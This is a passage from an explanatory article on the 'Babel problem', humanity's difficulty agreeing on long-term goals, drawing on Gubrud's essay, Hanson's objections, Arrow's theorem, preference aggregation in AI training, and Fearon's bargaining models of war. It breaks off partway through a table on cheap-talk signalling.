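# The Babel problem: why a divided humanity struggles to agree on goals for its future

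## What the Babel problem is and where the idea comes from

The Babel problem is the difficulty that humanity's many communities have in understanding one another and in agreeing on goals for humanity as a whole. A community here means any group that acts as one in such choices or has someone to act for it, such as a state, faith, class, profession or company. The goals are long-term, such as a limit on global warming or a ban on a type of weapon, and would affect nearly everyone for decades. The physicist Mark Gubrud named the problem in a 2014 essay. Economists, political theorists and moral philosophers have studied much the same difficulty under other names.

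The image comes from the Book of Genesis (11:1–9). Everyone on earth speaks one language, and the people set out to make a name for themselves by building a city and a tower that will reach the heavens. God confuses their language so that they can no longer understand one another, then scatters them across the world, and the building stops.

The builders in the story share a goal and lose only the means of talking about it, so the story is a fairly pure case of failed communication. Later writers have extended the image well beyond this. Sarkar (2026), for instance, describes a "Filter Babel" in which AI systems generate media to suit each person until people live in private worlds with private languages. Some readers of Genesis regard the scattering as a benefit.

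### Gubrud's essay

Gubrud wrote *Babel and Beyond: Can Humanity Unite?* for a 2014 essay contest on the theme "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?" The contest was run by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which supports research on basic questions in physics and related fields. Its contests are open to everyone, and entrants, members and a panel of judges all help choose the winners, according to FQXi. Judges were to give one third of the weight to relevance and two thirds to interest, according to the call for entries, which the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2014) forwarded to a mailing list in *Essay contest*. The contest drew about 140 essays, according to Utopia or Dystopia's *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, a review by one of the entrants. These were argued essays for general readers, and Gubrud's thesis is best read as a conjecture that still needs evidence.

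Gubrud, who wrote the essay, was an experimental physicist who had spent much of his career on the dangers of new technology. He had taught at the University of North Carolina and worked in Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. He had called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 1988, and in 1997 he coined the term "artificial general intelligence". A reader asked him why he, an atheist, would build an essay on a Bible story. He answered that he respected the story's wisdom but rejected its moral, and that he wanted humanity to overcome Babel and build great towers.

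In his abstract he defines the Babel problem as "the failure of communication and the scattering and divisions of community". In the essay he says that a shared language is not enough, because even the clearest speech requires some effort from the listener. He also counts as Babel the failure "of community itself", entangled with conflict, anger, arrogance and impatience as well as with distance and the limits of the human mind. But if "Babel" already includes conflict and anger, the claim that it lies behind most human conflict is close to true by definition. Evidence could test the claim only if "Babel" meant something narrower, such as people's failure to understand one another.

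Gubrud calls the Babel problem the most fundamental problem of humanity, "and possibly the only real one". He thinks people could meet other global challenges easily enough if they could unite and combine what they know. But they disagree, often violently, about what a good future looks like and how to reach it, and he argues that they cannot get far with anything else until they overcome that disagreement. He also thinks that no professorship, peer-reviewed paper or official post is a consistently reliable guide to who is right, and that anyone who feels a debate is closed has probably become a partisan in it. Readers found examples in the essay itself. One pointed out that Gubrud had taken a side on how much havoc global warming would cause, and another that many Russians would dispute his account of the annexation of Crimea.

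Gubrud also argued that conflicting interests are not fundamentally what keeps people apart, a claim that matters more for what can be done about the problem. One reader objected that interests divide people, since everyone has an interest in preserving the earth but also a private reason to exploit it. Gubrud replied that common interests can divide people as well as unite them. People think conflicting interests keep them apart, he said, but the Babel problem has more to do with it. The reader's example is awkward for this view, because a fishing fleet can understand its rivals perfectly well and still gain by taking more than its share.

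Gubrud hoped that AI systems might offer a way out by helping people answer their own questions and carrying persuasion across the lines that divide them, provided that ordinary users controlled the technology. He called this conclusion tentative and told one critic that he was not entirely convinced by it.

### Hanson's objection and two rival diagnoses

Robin Hanson, an economist who had entered the same contest, gave the most searching reply. In the discussion under Gubrud's essay, he agreed that people would gain enormously from pooling their information and described his own attempts to help them do so. Before the World Wide Web, he had worked with Xanadu, an early hypertext project, because he hoped that linking bad arguments to their best rebuttals would fix bad debate. When he began to doubt this, he turned to prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer to a question and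 the price of the bet serves as a shared estimate of the odds.

After twenty-five years of work on these markets, Hanson had concluded that there is little demand for accurate estimates, however cheap they are. People hold beliefs for many other purposes, perhaps to show loyalty to their own side, and those purposes often conflict with accuracy. He wrote, "We have babel because that's mostly what people want," and expected people to ignore truthful AI systems for the same reason that they ignore good rebuttals.

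Gubrud conceded that people would probably balk at machines that told them unwelcome things, and gave this as one reason for leaving the technology in its users' hands. He added that some people and institutions do want the truth, or at least think they do. He was also convinced that AI systems would be powerful persuaders, especially if they worked through existing connections between people instead of confronting opponents directly. He suggested that the public might distrust prediction markets because they give more votes to people with more money to bet. Hanson answered that the markets had a consistent record of accuracy against other methods in the same unequal society. Gubrud replied that he had been trying to explain why the markets were unpopular, whatever their record.

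Giving users control does little to answer Hanson's point, since a person who would rather not hear a rebuttal can use his own tool to avoid it. Persuasive systems might answer it, but they could bring people to a common opinion without making them understand one another any better. Gubrud expected such systems to use whatever made their messages effective, and he noted that some people are hooked on fear, hate and anger. Hanson's argument is also limited because it rests on one man's experience with a small family of tools, which may have failed to spread for other reasons, including the one Gubrud offered. Hanson also thought that demand could change. He observed that where no firm keeps accounts, anyone who proposes to start seems to be accusing a colleague of theft, but where every firm keeps them, anyone who proposes to stop seems to be asking for permission to steal. Prediction markets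 might one day benefit from a similar norm. If so, people's indifference to accuracy depends partly on what those around them do.

Hanson's own entry gave a different diagnosis. In *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared humanity to a swimmer clinging to a log in a fast river at night. The swimmer should look for the rocks ahead and the few places within reach rather than wonder which river would be nicest. Hanson argued that people have very limited abilities to coordinate, especially over larger distances and longer times. There is no world government, and existing organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He thought that seeing the rock was hard and deciding which way to swim was easy. Gubrud's view is nearly the reverse, that people cannot agree on which way to swim. Hanson's picture fits dangers that everyone would recognise, such as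 an approaching asteroid, better than it fits a choice between two kinds of society.

Robert de Neufville, a writer associated with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gave a different explanation in a passage that Utopia or Dystopia reproduces. He observed that a single person with all the knowledge and powers of the human race would find it relatively easy to avoid nuclear war and environmental catastrophe. But humanity is billions of people with different interests and different visions of the future. Everyone has a stake in survival, but most people get little personal benefit from making sacrifices for it. Each would prefer that others made the sacrifices, and better communication would not change that.

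### Four obstacles under one name

Another entrant, Margarita Iudin, complained to Gubrud that Babel symbolises many things, some of them good. Later use of the phrase supports her point. David Dumaresq's opinion piece for AI and Faith, *The Man Who Invented AGI and the Tower We’re Still Building*, describes the Babel problem as humanity's persistent inability to "coordinate, communicate, and act collectively". A group can have one of these abilities without the others. The name covers at least four obstacles: conflicting interests, failed communication, failed collective action, and the lack of any well-defined group preference.

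An example helps to distinguish them. Two towns lie on the same river, one upstream of the other, and must decide whether to build a dam. Each town has preferences, which here means a ranking of the options. A town prefers the dam if it would choose the dam over leaving the river as it is.

**Conflicting interests.** Suppose that the towns understand each other perfectly and that a court will enforce any agreement they sign. The dam would bring the upper town 4 million a year in power and irrigation, and would cost the lower town 6 million a year in lost water and fish. The upper town would pay at most 4 million in compensation and the lower town would need at least 6, so no payment could make the dam a *Pareto improvement*, the economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. If the upper town stood to gain 6 million and the lower town to lose only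 4, any yearly payment between those two sums would leave both better off. Resolving conflicting interests therefore requires something to trade or, failing that, a way of deciding who gives way that both sides accept.

Interests may also conflict only in part. Perhaps both towns want a dam, but each wants it at its own end of the valley, where it would bring that town the most work. Either site is better for both towns than no dam. This is a *coordination game with conflict*, in which everyone prefers agreement to disagreement but each prefers a different agreement. The towns could settle the matter by tossing a coin or having the winner compensate the loser, but they could also hold out for years.

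**Failed communication.** Now suppose that a low dam with gates would benefit each town by 3 million a year. The upper town proposes this dam but calls it only "a dam". People in the lower town have only ever seen high dams, so they imagine a wall that would dry up their river, and vote against it. The towns' interests do not conflict, and a drawing from an engineer they both trust would probably be enough to resolve the misunderstanding. Gubrud's diagnosis fits this case best. Hanson's objection applies here too, because the drawing is useless if people in the lower town vote against their neighbours out of habit and do not care to look at it.

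**Failed collective action.** In this version both towns want the same dam on the same site, and both know it. The dam is worth 5 million to each town and costs 8 million to build. If they split the cost, each pays 4 million and comes out 1 million ahead. If one town builds the dam alone, it loses 3 million, while the other gains 5 million without paying. Each town can reason that it is better off not paying, because it gets the dam for free if its neighbour pays and avoids a 3 million loss if its neighbour doesn't. So neither pays, and both miss a gain they knew was available. This is a *collective action problem*, in which all want the same result but each gains by leaving the cost to others. De Neufville had this structure in mind when he wrote about the future of the species. Promises alone do not solve the problem, since each town still gains by breaking its promise. A binding contract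 would, as would a deposit that a town forfeits if it fails to pay.

**No well-defined group preference.** Finally, suppose the towns have agreed to settle the matter by majority vote. The voters fall into three equal groups. Farmers most want a high dam, then a low one, then no dam. Fishers most want a low dam, which would steady the flow, but would rather have no dam than a high one. Taxpayers most want no dam, but if the towns must spend the money, they prefer a high dam that will earn it back to a low one. Farmers and taxpayers form a majority for the high dam over the low one, farmers and fishers for the low dam over none, and fishers and taxpayers for no dam over the high one. The towns have an accepted way to settle their differences, but it gives no answer here because every option loses to another. Although each voter has a clear ranking, the towns together have none, so a mediator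 who asks what "the towns" really want is asking about something that does not exist. They need a different voting rule or a shorter list of options, and whoever chooses either one will influence the result.

A remedy for one obstacle can be useless or even harmful against another. If the towns have misunderstood each other, a strict contract may bind one of them to a dam it never meant to accept. If their interests conflict, franker talk may show each side that the other is more determined than it had supposed. An outsider who sees only that the river has no dam cannot tell which obstacle is responsible, and the same is true of a stalled treaty or a failed summit. It would help to see what happens when one condition changes and the others stay the same. If Gubrud is right that failed communication is the main obstacle, then people who come to understand one another better should agree more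 often, even when nobody has offered them a better deal or threatened them with a penalty.

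## Theory of voting: why many preferences may not add up to one goal

Communities can understand one another perfectly and still have no common preference. The two towns were in this position when they voted on their dam. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, shows how general this problem is and what communities must give up to avoid it.

Suppose that three communities of equal size must decide whether to develop a powerful new technology fast, develop it slowly under shared rules, or halt it. Community A ranks fast first, then slow, then halt. B ranks slow first, then halt, then fast. C ranks halt first, then fast, then slow. C may prefer an open race to slow development because it fears that A and B would write the shared rules to shut it out for good.

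Fast beats slow with the votes of A and C, slow beats halt with the votes of A and B, and halt beats fast with the votes of B and C. This is a *voting cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever option the communities choose, two of the three would prefer another.

An assembly might try to get round this by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third. If it starts with fast against slow, fast wins and then loses to halt. Starting with slow against halt makes fast the final winner, and starting with halt against fast makes slow the final winner. The option held back until the last vote wins every time, so whoever sets the order of votes picks the winner. Dourado's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* cites an article by Levine and Plott on how people can manipulate a democracy by controlling its agenda in this way.

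Communities that anticipate the trick can vote differently. If halt comes last, A knows that fast would lose to halt, so A does better to vote for slow in the first round. Slow then beats fast, and then halt. But the order still decides the outcome. When everyone looks ahead, slow wins if halt comes last, halt wins if fast comes last, and fast wins if slow comes last.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his contemporaries studied voting rules one at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in work published in 1950 and 1951, instead listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules met them. A rule here is any method of turning people's rankings into a ranking for the group. In plain words, the five conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) are:

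- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third. This condition is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

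Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options and at least two people.

The result depends largely on the independence condition, which forces the rule to settle each pair of options separately. Suppose that A and B together can get slow ranked above halt against C's wishes, as they can under majority rule. Only A prefers fast to halt, so if the rule puts fast above halt, A has prevailed alone against the other two. If it doesn't, halt is at least level with fast, and since slow is above halt, slow must be above fast. Only B prefers slow to fast, so in that case B has prevailed alone.

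Either way, one community has overruled the other two on some pair of options. By the independence condition, it can do so again whatever anyone thinks of the third option, and a few similar steps extend its power to every pair, which makes it a dictator. If A and B together could not overrule C, a similar argument shows that C could overrule them. With more communities, repeating the argument shrinks the winning group until one member is left.

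Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved that any rule that meets the theorem's other four conditions will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle that runs through every option. An assembly using such a rule to rank ten proposals could find that none was best, worst or at any definite place in between.

Finding a rule that only rarely produces cycles may not be enough. *Classification aggregation* (2026) recounts a result by Gil Kalai about rules that decide each pair of options separately and treat all options alike. If people's rankings are random, any such rule that seldom produces a cycle is close to a dictatorship. Real rankings are far from random, though, since people share histories, interests and arguments.

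Arrow's theorem shows that any voting rule that must handle every possible combination of rankings will fail to meet his conditions for some of them, but agreement may still be possible in practice. If all three communities ranked slow first, majority voting would choose it. Majority voting also meets the conditions when there are only two options, although someone has to decide which two. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent, while others reply that it is unreasonable to demand all five conditions at once.

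### When the options lie along one line

Cycles disappear if everyone sees the options as points on the same line and likes them less the further they lie from a favourite point. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Halt, slow and fast form a line from the least development to the most. A and B have single-peaked preferences on this line, but C does not, because C likes both ends better than the middle. If C came to prefer slow to fast, slow would beat fast with the votes of B and C, and would beat halt with the votes of A and B.

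Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always yields a ranking when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. The voters can disagree completely about which option is best, as long as they judge the options along the same scale.

Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three original rankings are not single-peaked on any ordering of the options, so rearranging the line cannot fit C's ranking alongside the other two. C cares about who will control the technology as well as how fast it arrives. Choices about humanity's future usually raise several such issues at once, and a second issue can bring the cycles back.

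The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some support to Gubrud's hope for better communication, citing evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards a common line. An honest explanation might be enough to end the cycle if C has misread the proposed rules, but if A and B really mean to shut C out, they would have to change the rules.

### Giving up one of Arrow's conditions

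Few people would want a dictator, or a rule that could override a unanimous preference. A milder change is to require less than a full ranking, so that slow could rank above fast even though both tied with halt. Allan Gibbard showed that this gives a veto to each member of some group. If A, B and C all hold vetoes, no option can beat any other, because they disagree about every pair of options. Bodies that decide by consensus often become deadlocked in a similar way. If companies are already developing the technology fast, a deadlock has the same effect as choosing fast.

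Giving up independence allows the *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its third. In the example, every option gets six points, so they tie. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, slow development under slightly worse rules, and every community ranks it just below the original slow option. With four points for a first choice, slow gets 9, fast 8, halt 7 and the new option 6. Nobody prefers the new option to slow, but adding it makes slow win. Adding a near-copy of halt would have made halt win instead, so the power to pick the winner now lies with whoever writes the list of options rather than whoever orders the votes.

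Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings. In the four-way count, C gets its third choice, slow. If it claims to rank fast first, halt second and slow last, fast wins by 9 points to 8, and C gets its second choice. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. But Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that someone can sometimes gain by misreporting under any ranking-based voting method that involves no chance, has no dictator and lets three or more options win.

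### Adding up strengths of preference

A ranking leaves out how much people care. Economists can measure this for one person or community by asking about gambles. Suppose A gives fast a value of 10, slow 6 and halt 0. Then A finds a guarantee of slow exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of fast and a 40 per cent chance of halt. These numbers are called *utilities*.

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument in 1955 for adding up the communities' preferences. Suppose that each community, and society as a whole, judges gambles by their expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every community is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the communities' utilities. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting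 Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later economists supplied other proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that his conclusion also holds approximately when the assumptions are nearly true, which is useful because a real assembly would be unlikely to satisfy them exactly.

With equal weights, the example comes out as follows.

| | Fast | Slow | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
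| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Total if C's numbers are doubled | 18 | 16 | 25 |

Slow wins on the first set of totals, and the cycle is gone. But C could just as well have written 8, 0 and 20, because doubling all its numbers does not change its choices among gambles. With those numbers, halt wins easily. The result depends on how many units of C's utility equal one unit of A's, and asking about gambles cannot reveal that.

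Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring strength of preference escapes the impossibility only if the strengths can be compared between people. One convention is to give every community the same range, such as the 0 to 10 used in the first set of numbers. A community that fast development would destroy then gets the same range as one it would only annoy, so the convention is less fair than it seems.

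Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose using a good as a common unit for comparing people's utility. The good qualifies if, for every person, an extra unit of it always adds the same amount to that person's utility, whatever they already have. They extend the idea to abstract goods. But a group may have several possible units or none, and different units can lead to different rankings, so choosing between them takes a further economic or moral judgement. A community that regards a halt as a sacred duty may also refuse to measure its value in any good that its neighbours value.

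A high utility may also reflect how a community chooses between risky options and be a poor guide to how well its members would live. The philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025, *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*). Mongin (1994) endorses Broome's modest view that the theorem cannot establish a moral theory but can help people understand one. Harsanyi's result gives communities that already know how to compare their gains and losses a good reason to add them up, but it is much less help to communities that disagree about the comparison.

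Adding also rewards exaggeration. If the communities report their own numbers, C gains by doubling its own, and A can respond by multiplying its own by ten. A limit of 10 would stop this escalation but still allow exaggeration within the limit. Suppose A really valued slow at only 4. Halt would then win by 15 to 14, but A could prevent this by reporting 9 for slow. The communities could instead back their claims with money, which would make exaggeration costly but give rich communities more say.

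Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method that gives people less to gain from exaggerating. People grade each option, say from excellent to terrible, and the median grade mainly decides the result. If the numbers in the table are grades, slow wins with a median of 6, against 5 for halt and 4 for fast. C gains nothing by raising its 10 for halt to 20, because the median for halt is still 5. Choosing by the median meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But Balinski and Laraki insist that voters must share a common language of grades. If "good" means something quite different in each community, an impossibility closely related to Arrow's applies, and failed communication would then be the obstacle.

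### Future people and the choice of voters

Arrow's problem starts from a fixed list of people whose preferences count. That list is hard to draw up for a long-term goal, because most of those who would live with the result may not have been born yet and so cannot vote. Present voters may care about them, and experiments on voting for future generations try to measure this concern, but present voters can only guess what future people would want.

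The guess can decide which option wins. Suppose A, B and C add future generations to the table as a fourth community. If they guess that future people would give fast 0, slow 6 and halt 10, the totals become 14, 22 and 25, and halt wins. If they guess 10, 6 and 0, the totals become 24, 22 and 15, and fast wins. Each present community has a motive to believe its descendants will agree with it. The choice may also shape what later people value, so that those raised with the technology approve of it and those raised without it do not miss it.

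The living pose a similar problem. Suppose A, B and C are states with 50, 25 and 15 million people, and everyone in each state shares its ranking. If each state has one vote, there is a cycle. If each person has one vote, A's people are a majority and fast wins. Now suppose A and B each have their own faith, while C's people belong to three others. If each faith has one vote, C's people hold three of the five votes and halt wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

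Voting cannot easily settle which of the three is right, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it. Each also has advantages. Counting persons treats people as equals but lets a large state outvote all the others. Counting states protects small ones, but a state's official ranking may hide the fact that most of its citizens disagree with it, or even that their majority preferences form a cycle.

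### Choosing values for AI systems

Developers of AI systems face a small version of this problem when they train a system on the judgements of people who disagree. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot" because the training formula combines conflicting preferences without anyone openly choosing a voting rule.

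*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews the finding that, with unlimited data and complete freedom in how to score each answer, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. The method fits the scores so that each answer's predicted rate of winning comparisons matches its actual rate, on average. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the answers that win most often rank highest. As a result, answers that most people find acceptable tend to rank above answers that some people love and others hate.

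Like the Borda count, the method is also vulnerable to near-copies. A language model can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, and their number can change the scores, much as the second version of slow changed the result for A, B and C. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must then decide what counts as close.

Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count because they must score every answer with one limited formula. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a broad class of training methods, such a model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. The proof uses a simplified reward model, and later work extended the result to richer ones. Simple comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. If each person makes only one comparison, developers cannot tell a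 group that hardly cares from one split into two passionate halves. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under some further assumptions.

One alternative is to stop forcing preferences into a single ranking. *Nash learning from human feedback* seeks a way of answering that does at least as well as any other when people compare the results. If their preferences form a cycle, the system spreads its answers across the options. For A, B and C, it would choose fast, slow or halt with a one-in-three chance each. That may suit a chatbot, which can answer the same question thousands of times. But a community that must decide once about a technology would get a single draw, and two of the three people would prefer another option to the one drawn.

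In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested negotiation instead, having two language-model agents bargain over hospital triage for three rounds. One agent followed an ethical framework, while the other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour some demographic groups over clinical need. Neither agent's own allocation was ethically adequate, but their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. Chaki and colleagues conclude that deliberation works within Arrow's limits without removing them. Researchers can set the fairness criteria for an experiment, but communities choosing a future would also have to agree on them.

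Developers, too, have to decide who votes. A small group of evaluators supplies the comparisons, and the reward model extends their judgements to everyone who uses the system. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by training separate reward models for groups with different views, so that people who want different things from a chatbot can each have their own version. A, B and C cannot separate their choices in this way if fast development in A would affect all three.

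## Theory of bargaining: why communities that would gain from a deal may not reach one

A voting rule helps only communities that have agreed to accept its results. States, faiths and companies more often settle common goals by bargaining, in which any party can refuse. They may fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit all of them.

Suppose two communities need to agree on one goal, such as a single standard for a technology they share, but have different favourites. If both pick the same goal, the community that favours it gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 1. If they pick different goals, both get 0. A community insists when it picks its own favourite and gives way when it picks the other's. The table lists the first community's payoff first.

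| | Second insists | Second gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First insists | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| First gives way | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is the coordination game with conflict that the two towns faced when each wanted the dam at its own end of the valley. If one community insists and the other gives way, neither gains by changing its choice alone. But each wants to be the one that insists, and the game has no rule for deciding which should give way.

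In another equilibrium, both communities leave their choice to chance. Let p be the probability that the first community insists. The second then gets 3(1 − p) on average by insisting, since it wins only when the first gives way, and p by giving way. If one of these averages were larger, the second would always make that choice rather than leave it to chance. So 3(1 − p) must equal p, which gives p = 3/4. By the same reasoning, the second community also insists with probability 3/4.

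When each community insists on its own favourite three times in four, both insist 9/16 of the time and both give way 1/16 of the time, so they choose the same option only 3/8 of the time. Each gets 3/4 on average, less than the 1 it would have got by accepting the other's favourite from the start. Tossing a coin to choose between the two favourites would give each of them 2 on average, and it would need no enforcement, because a community that defied the result alone would get 0.

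### Bluffs and broken promises

Real communities can make offers and counteroffers instead of guessing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they still fail to agree when the result is war, the most damaging kind of failure. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome the war would have produced.

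In his example, two states must divide 100 dollars. Either can start a war that costs each side 20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Each state can expect an average of 30 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30. Economists give much the same explanation for why people pay for a trial when they could settle out of court, and the reasoning extends to any talks whose failure hurts everyone.

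Fearon found two good explanations for why rational leaders might still miss such a deal. One is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not, and has a motive to lie about them. Suppose war would cost the second state either 20 or 40 dollars, and only that state knows which. If the cost is 20 it will accept 30 dollars, and if the cost is 40 it will accept 10. The first state can demand 70 and be sure of peace, or demand 90 and risk a war. If it thinks the higher cost is 80 per cent likely, demanding 90 brings it 78 on average, which is more than the sure 70, so it takes the risk. One time in five the cost turns out to be 20, and the two states fight even though a deal could have left both better off.

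The first state could ask, but a state that would lose a lot in a war would give the same defiant answer as one that would lose little. Fearon showed that in this kind of bargaining, an announcement that carries no penalty for the state making it changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders understood the warning but did not believe it. The German secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

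A state can make itself more credible by doing something that a bluffer would not risk, such as mobilising its army, but this may also make war more likely. Sometimes a state cannot reveal the truth without weakening its position. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it.

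Fearon's other explanation is that the parties may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, even when neither is hiding anything. Suppose that the two states must divide 100 dollars every year for ten years, and that the winner of a war would get all the money from then on. The second state has an even chance of winning this year, but only a one in ten chance from next year on, because its rival is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 480 to the second state, which is half of 1,000 less the 20 that war costs. An even split every year would be worth 500 to each side, so both would prefer it to war. But from next year, fighting would be worth only 70 to the second state (a tenth of the remaining 900, less 20), so its rival could cut its total share to that amount. Even if the second state received the whole 100 this year, it would end up with only 170, so it attacks now.

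The weaker state in this example fears the peace it would have to accept, not a later invasion. If there were only two years to divide, it would not attack, because fighting would be worth 80 and waiting could bring it up to 100. The rising state might avoid the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensating rivals with territory. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies his argument to states competing over AI and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

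A third possibility is that the stakes are indivisible. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, and the quarrel over which one led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon found this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually add money or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. A lottery gives each side a fair chance, but the loser may refuse to honour the result.

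These explanations treat each state as a single rational actor. Fearon set aside leaders who reason badly and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while others suffer the harm, though he thought the second kind very important in practice. This omission matters for any community with a representative, because the people who would gain from a deal may not be the ones who decide whether to accept it.

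### Why a longer future can delay agreement

Many political scientists had hoped that long relationships would make cooperation easier, because a state that will deal with its partners for decades has a lot to lose by cheating them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that states must agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and that a long relationship makes agreement harder.

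His reasoning depends on how much people *discount* the future, meaning how much less they value a benefit for each year of waiting. Suppose a deal gives a state a benefit worth 1 a year for ever, but by cheating it could seize 5 at once and then get nothing. At a discount rate of 10 per cent the deal is worth 10 today, so the state keeps its word, but at 25 per cent the deal is worth only 4, so the state cheats. Patience therefore helps to enforce agreements, as does quick detection of cheating.

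Now suppose the two communities receive their payoffs of 3 and 1 every year, starting when one of them gives way, and get nothing until then. The one that outlasts the other gets an extra 2 a year for ever, which is worth 20 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. For each year it holds out, a community forgoes the 1 it could have had by giving way. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if the other has at least a 1 in 20 chance of giving way within the year.

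In the equilibrium that Fearon studied, each community's chance of giving way is exactly high enough to make the other indifferent between waiting and giving way. If each has about a 5 per cent chance of giving way in any year, the average wait is ten years. If they are more patient and discount by only 2 per cent, the prize is worth 100, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the average wait is fifty years. On average, each gets no more from the contest than it would have got by giving way on the first day.

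This matters for global future goals because people intend them to last. A community that accepts a poor share of a carbon budget, or technology rules that favour its rivals, may have to live with them for decades, or forever in a case of lock-in, where later generations can no longer reverse the choice. The communities that care most about the distant future therefore have the strongest reason to bargain hard over the terms. Fearon's model also implies that states settle sooner when the gains from a deal will last only a short time. An expiry date might therefore speed up agreement, but a deal that expires soon can hardly set a long-term goal.

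Some historical cases fit this argument. States agree quickly on joint action to steady a currency, while border disputes and civil wars can last for years. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American team's authority ran out. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon interprets this as a decision to hold out in a costly contest for better terms later. But he admits that discount rates are very hard to measure, and border disputes differ from currency crises in many other ways.

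The model also leaves out compromise, since it allows only two deals. When bargainers can propose any split and know each other's position, the standard models predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure of each other's position, long standoffs can return, because a party can hold out to show that it can withstand delay. Having more parties may help. If France and Germany can credibly threaten to go ahead without Britain, as they did in talks on the European single market, Britain has less reason to delay. This threat does not work against a party whose consent is essential, such as a state with most of the world's reserves of a fuel that the others want to leave in the ground.

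### When talk is cheap

Fearon's states could not make themselves believed because their interests clashed. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much people can credibly tell each other when their interests only partly clash. They studied *cheap talk*, meaning messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and bind nobody.

Suppose a coastal community knows how dangerous the rising sea is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an inland community must decide how much to pay for defences. Before it hears from the coast, the inland community thinks every level of danger is equally likely. It wants its payment, measured on the same scale, to equal the danger. The coast wants the payment to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, the *bias*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual payment and the one it wants.

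An exact report would not be credible. If the inland community believed it, the coast would add b to the true figure, and if the inland community then subtracted b, the coast would add more. But the coast can sometimes be honest in vaguer terms. Suppose b is 0.1 and the coast can say only "low", for a danger below 0.3, or "high", for a danger from 0.3 to 1. The inland community pays the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is 0.2, the coast would like a payment of 0.3. It truthfully says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

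The dividing line must be at 0.3 because a coast facing exactly that danger wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two payments. With more words, the same condition must hold at every dividing line, and it makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N words and the shortest range has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be above zero, N words are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

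| Bias b | Most words the coast can credibly use | Where the dividing lines fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
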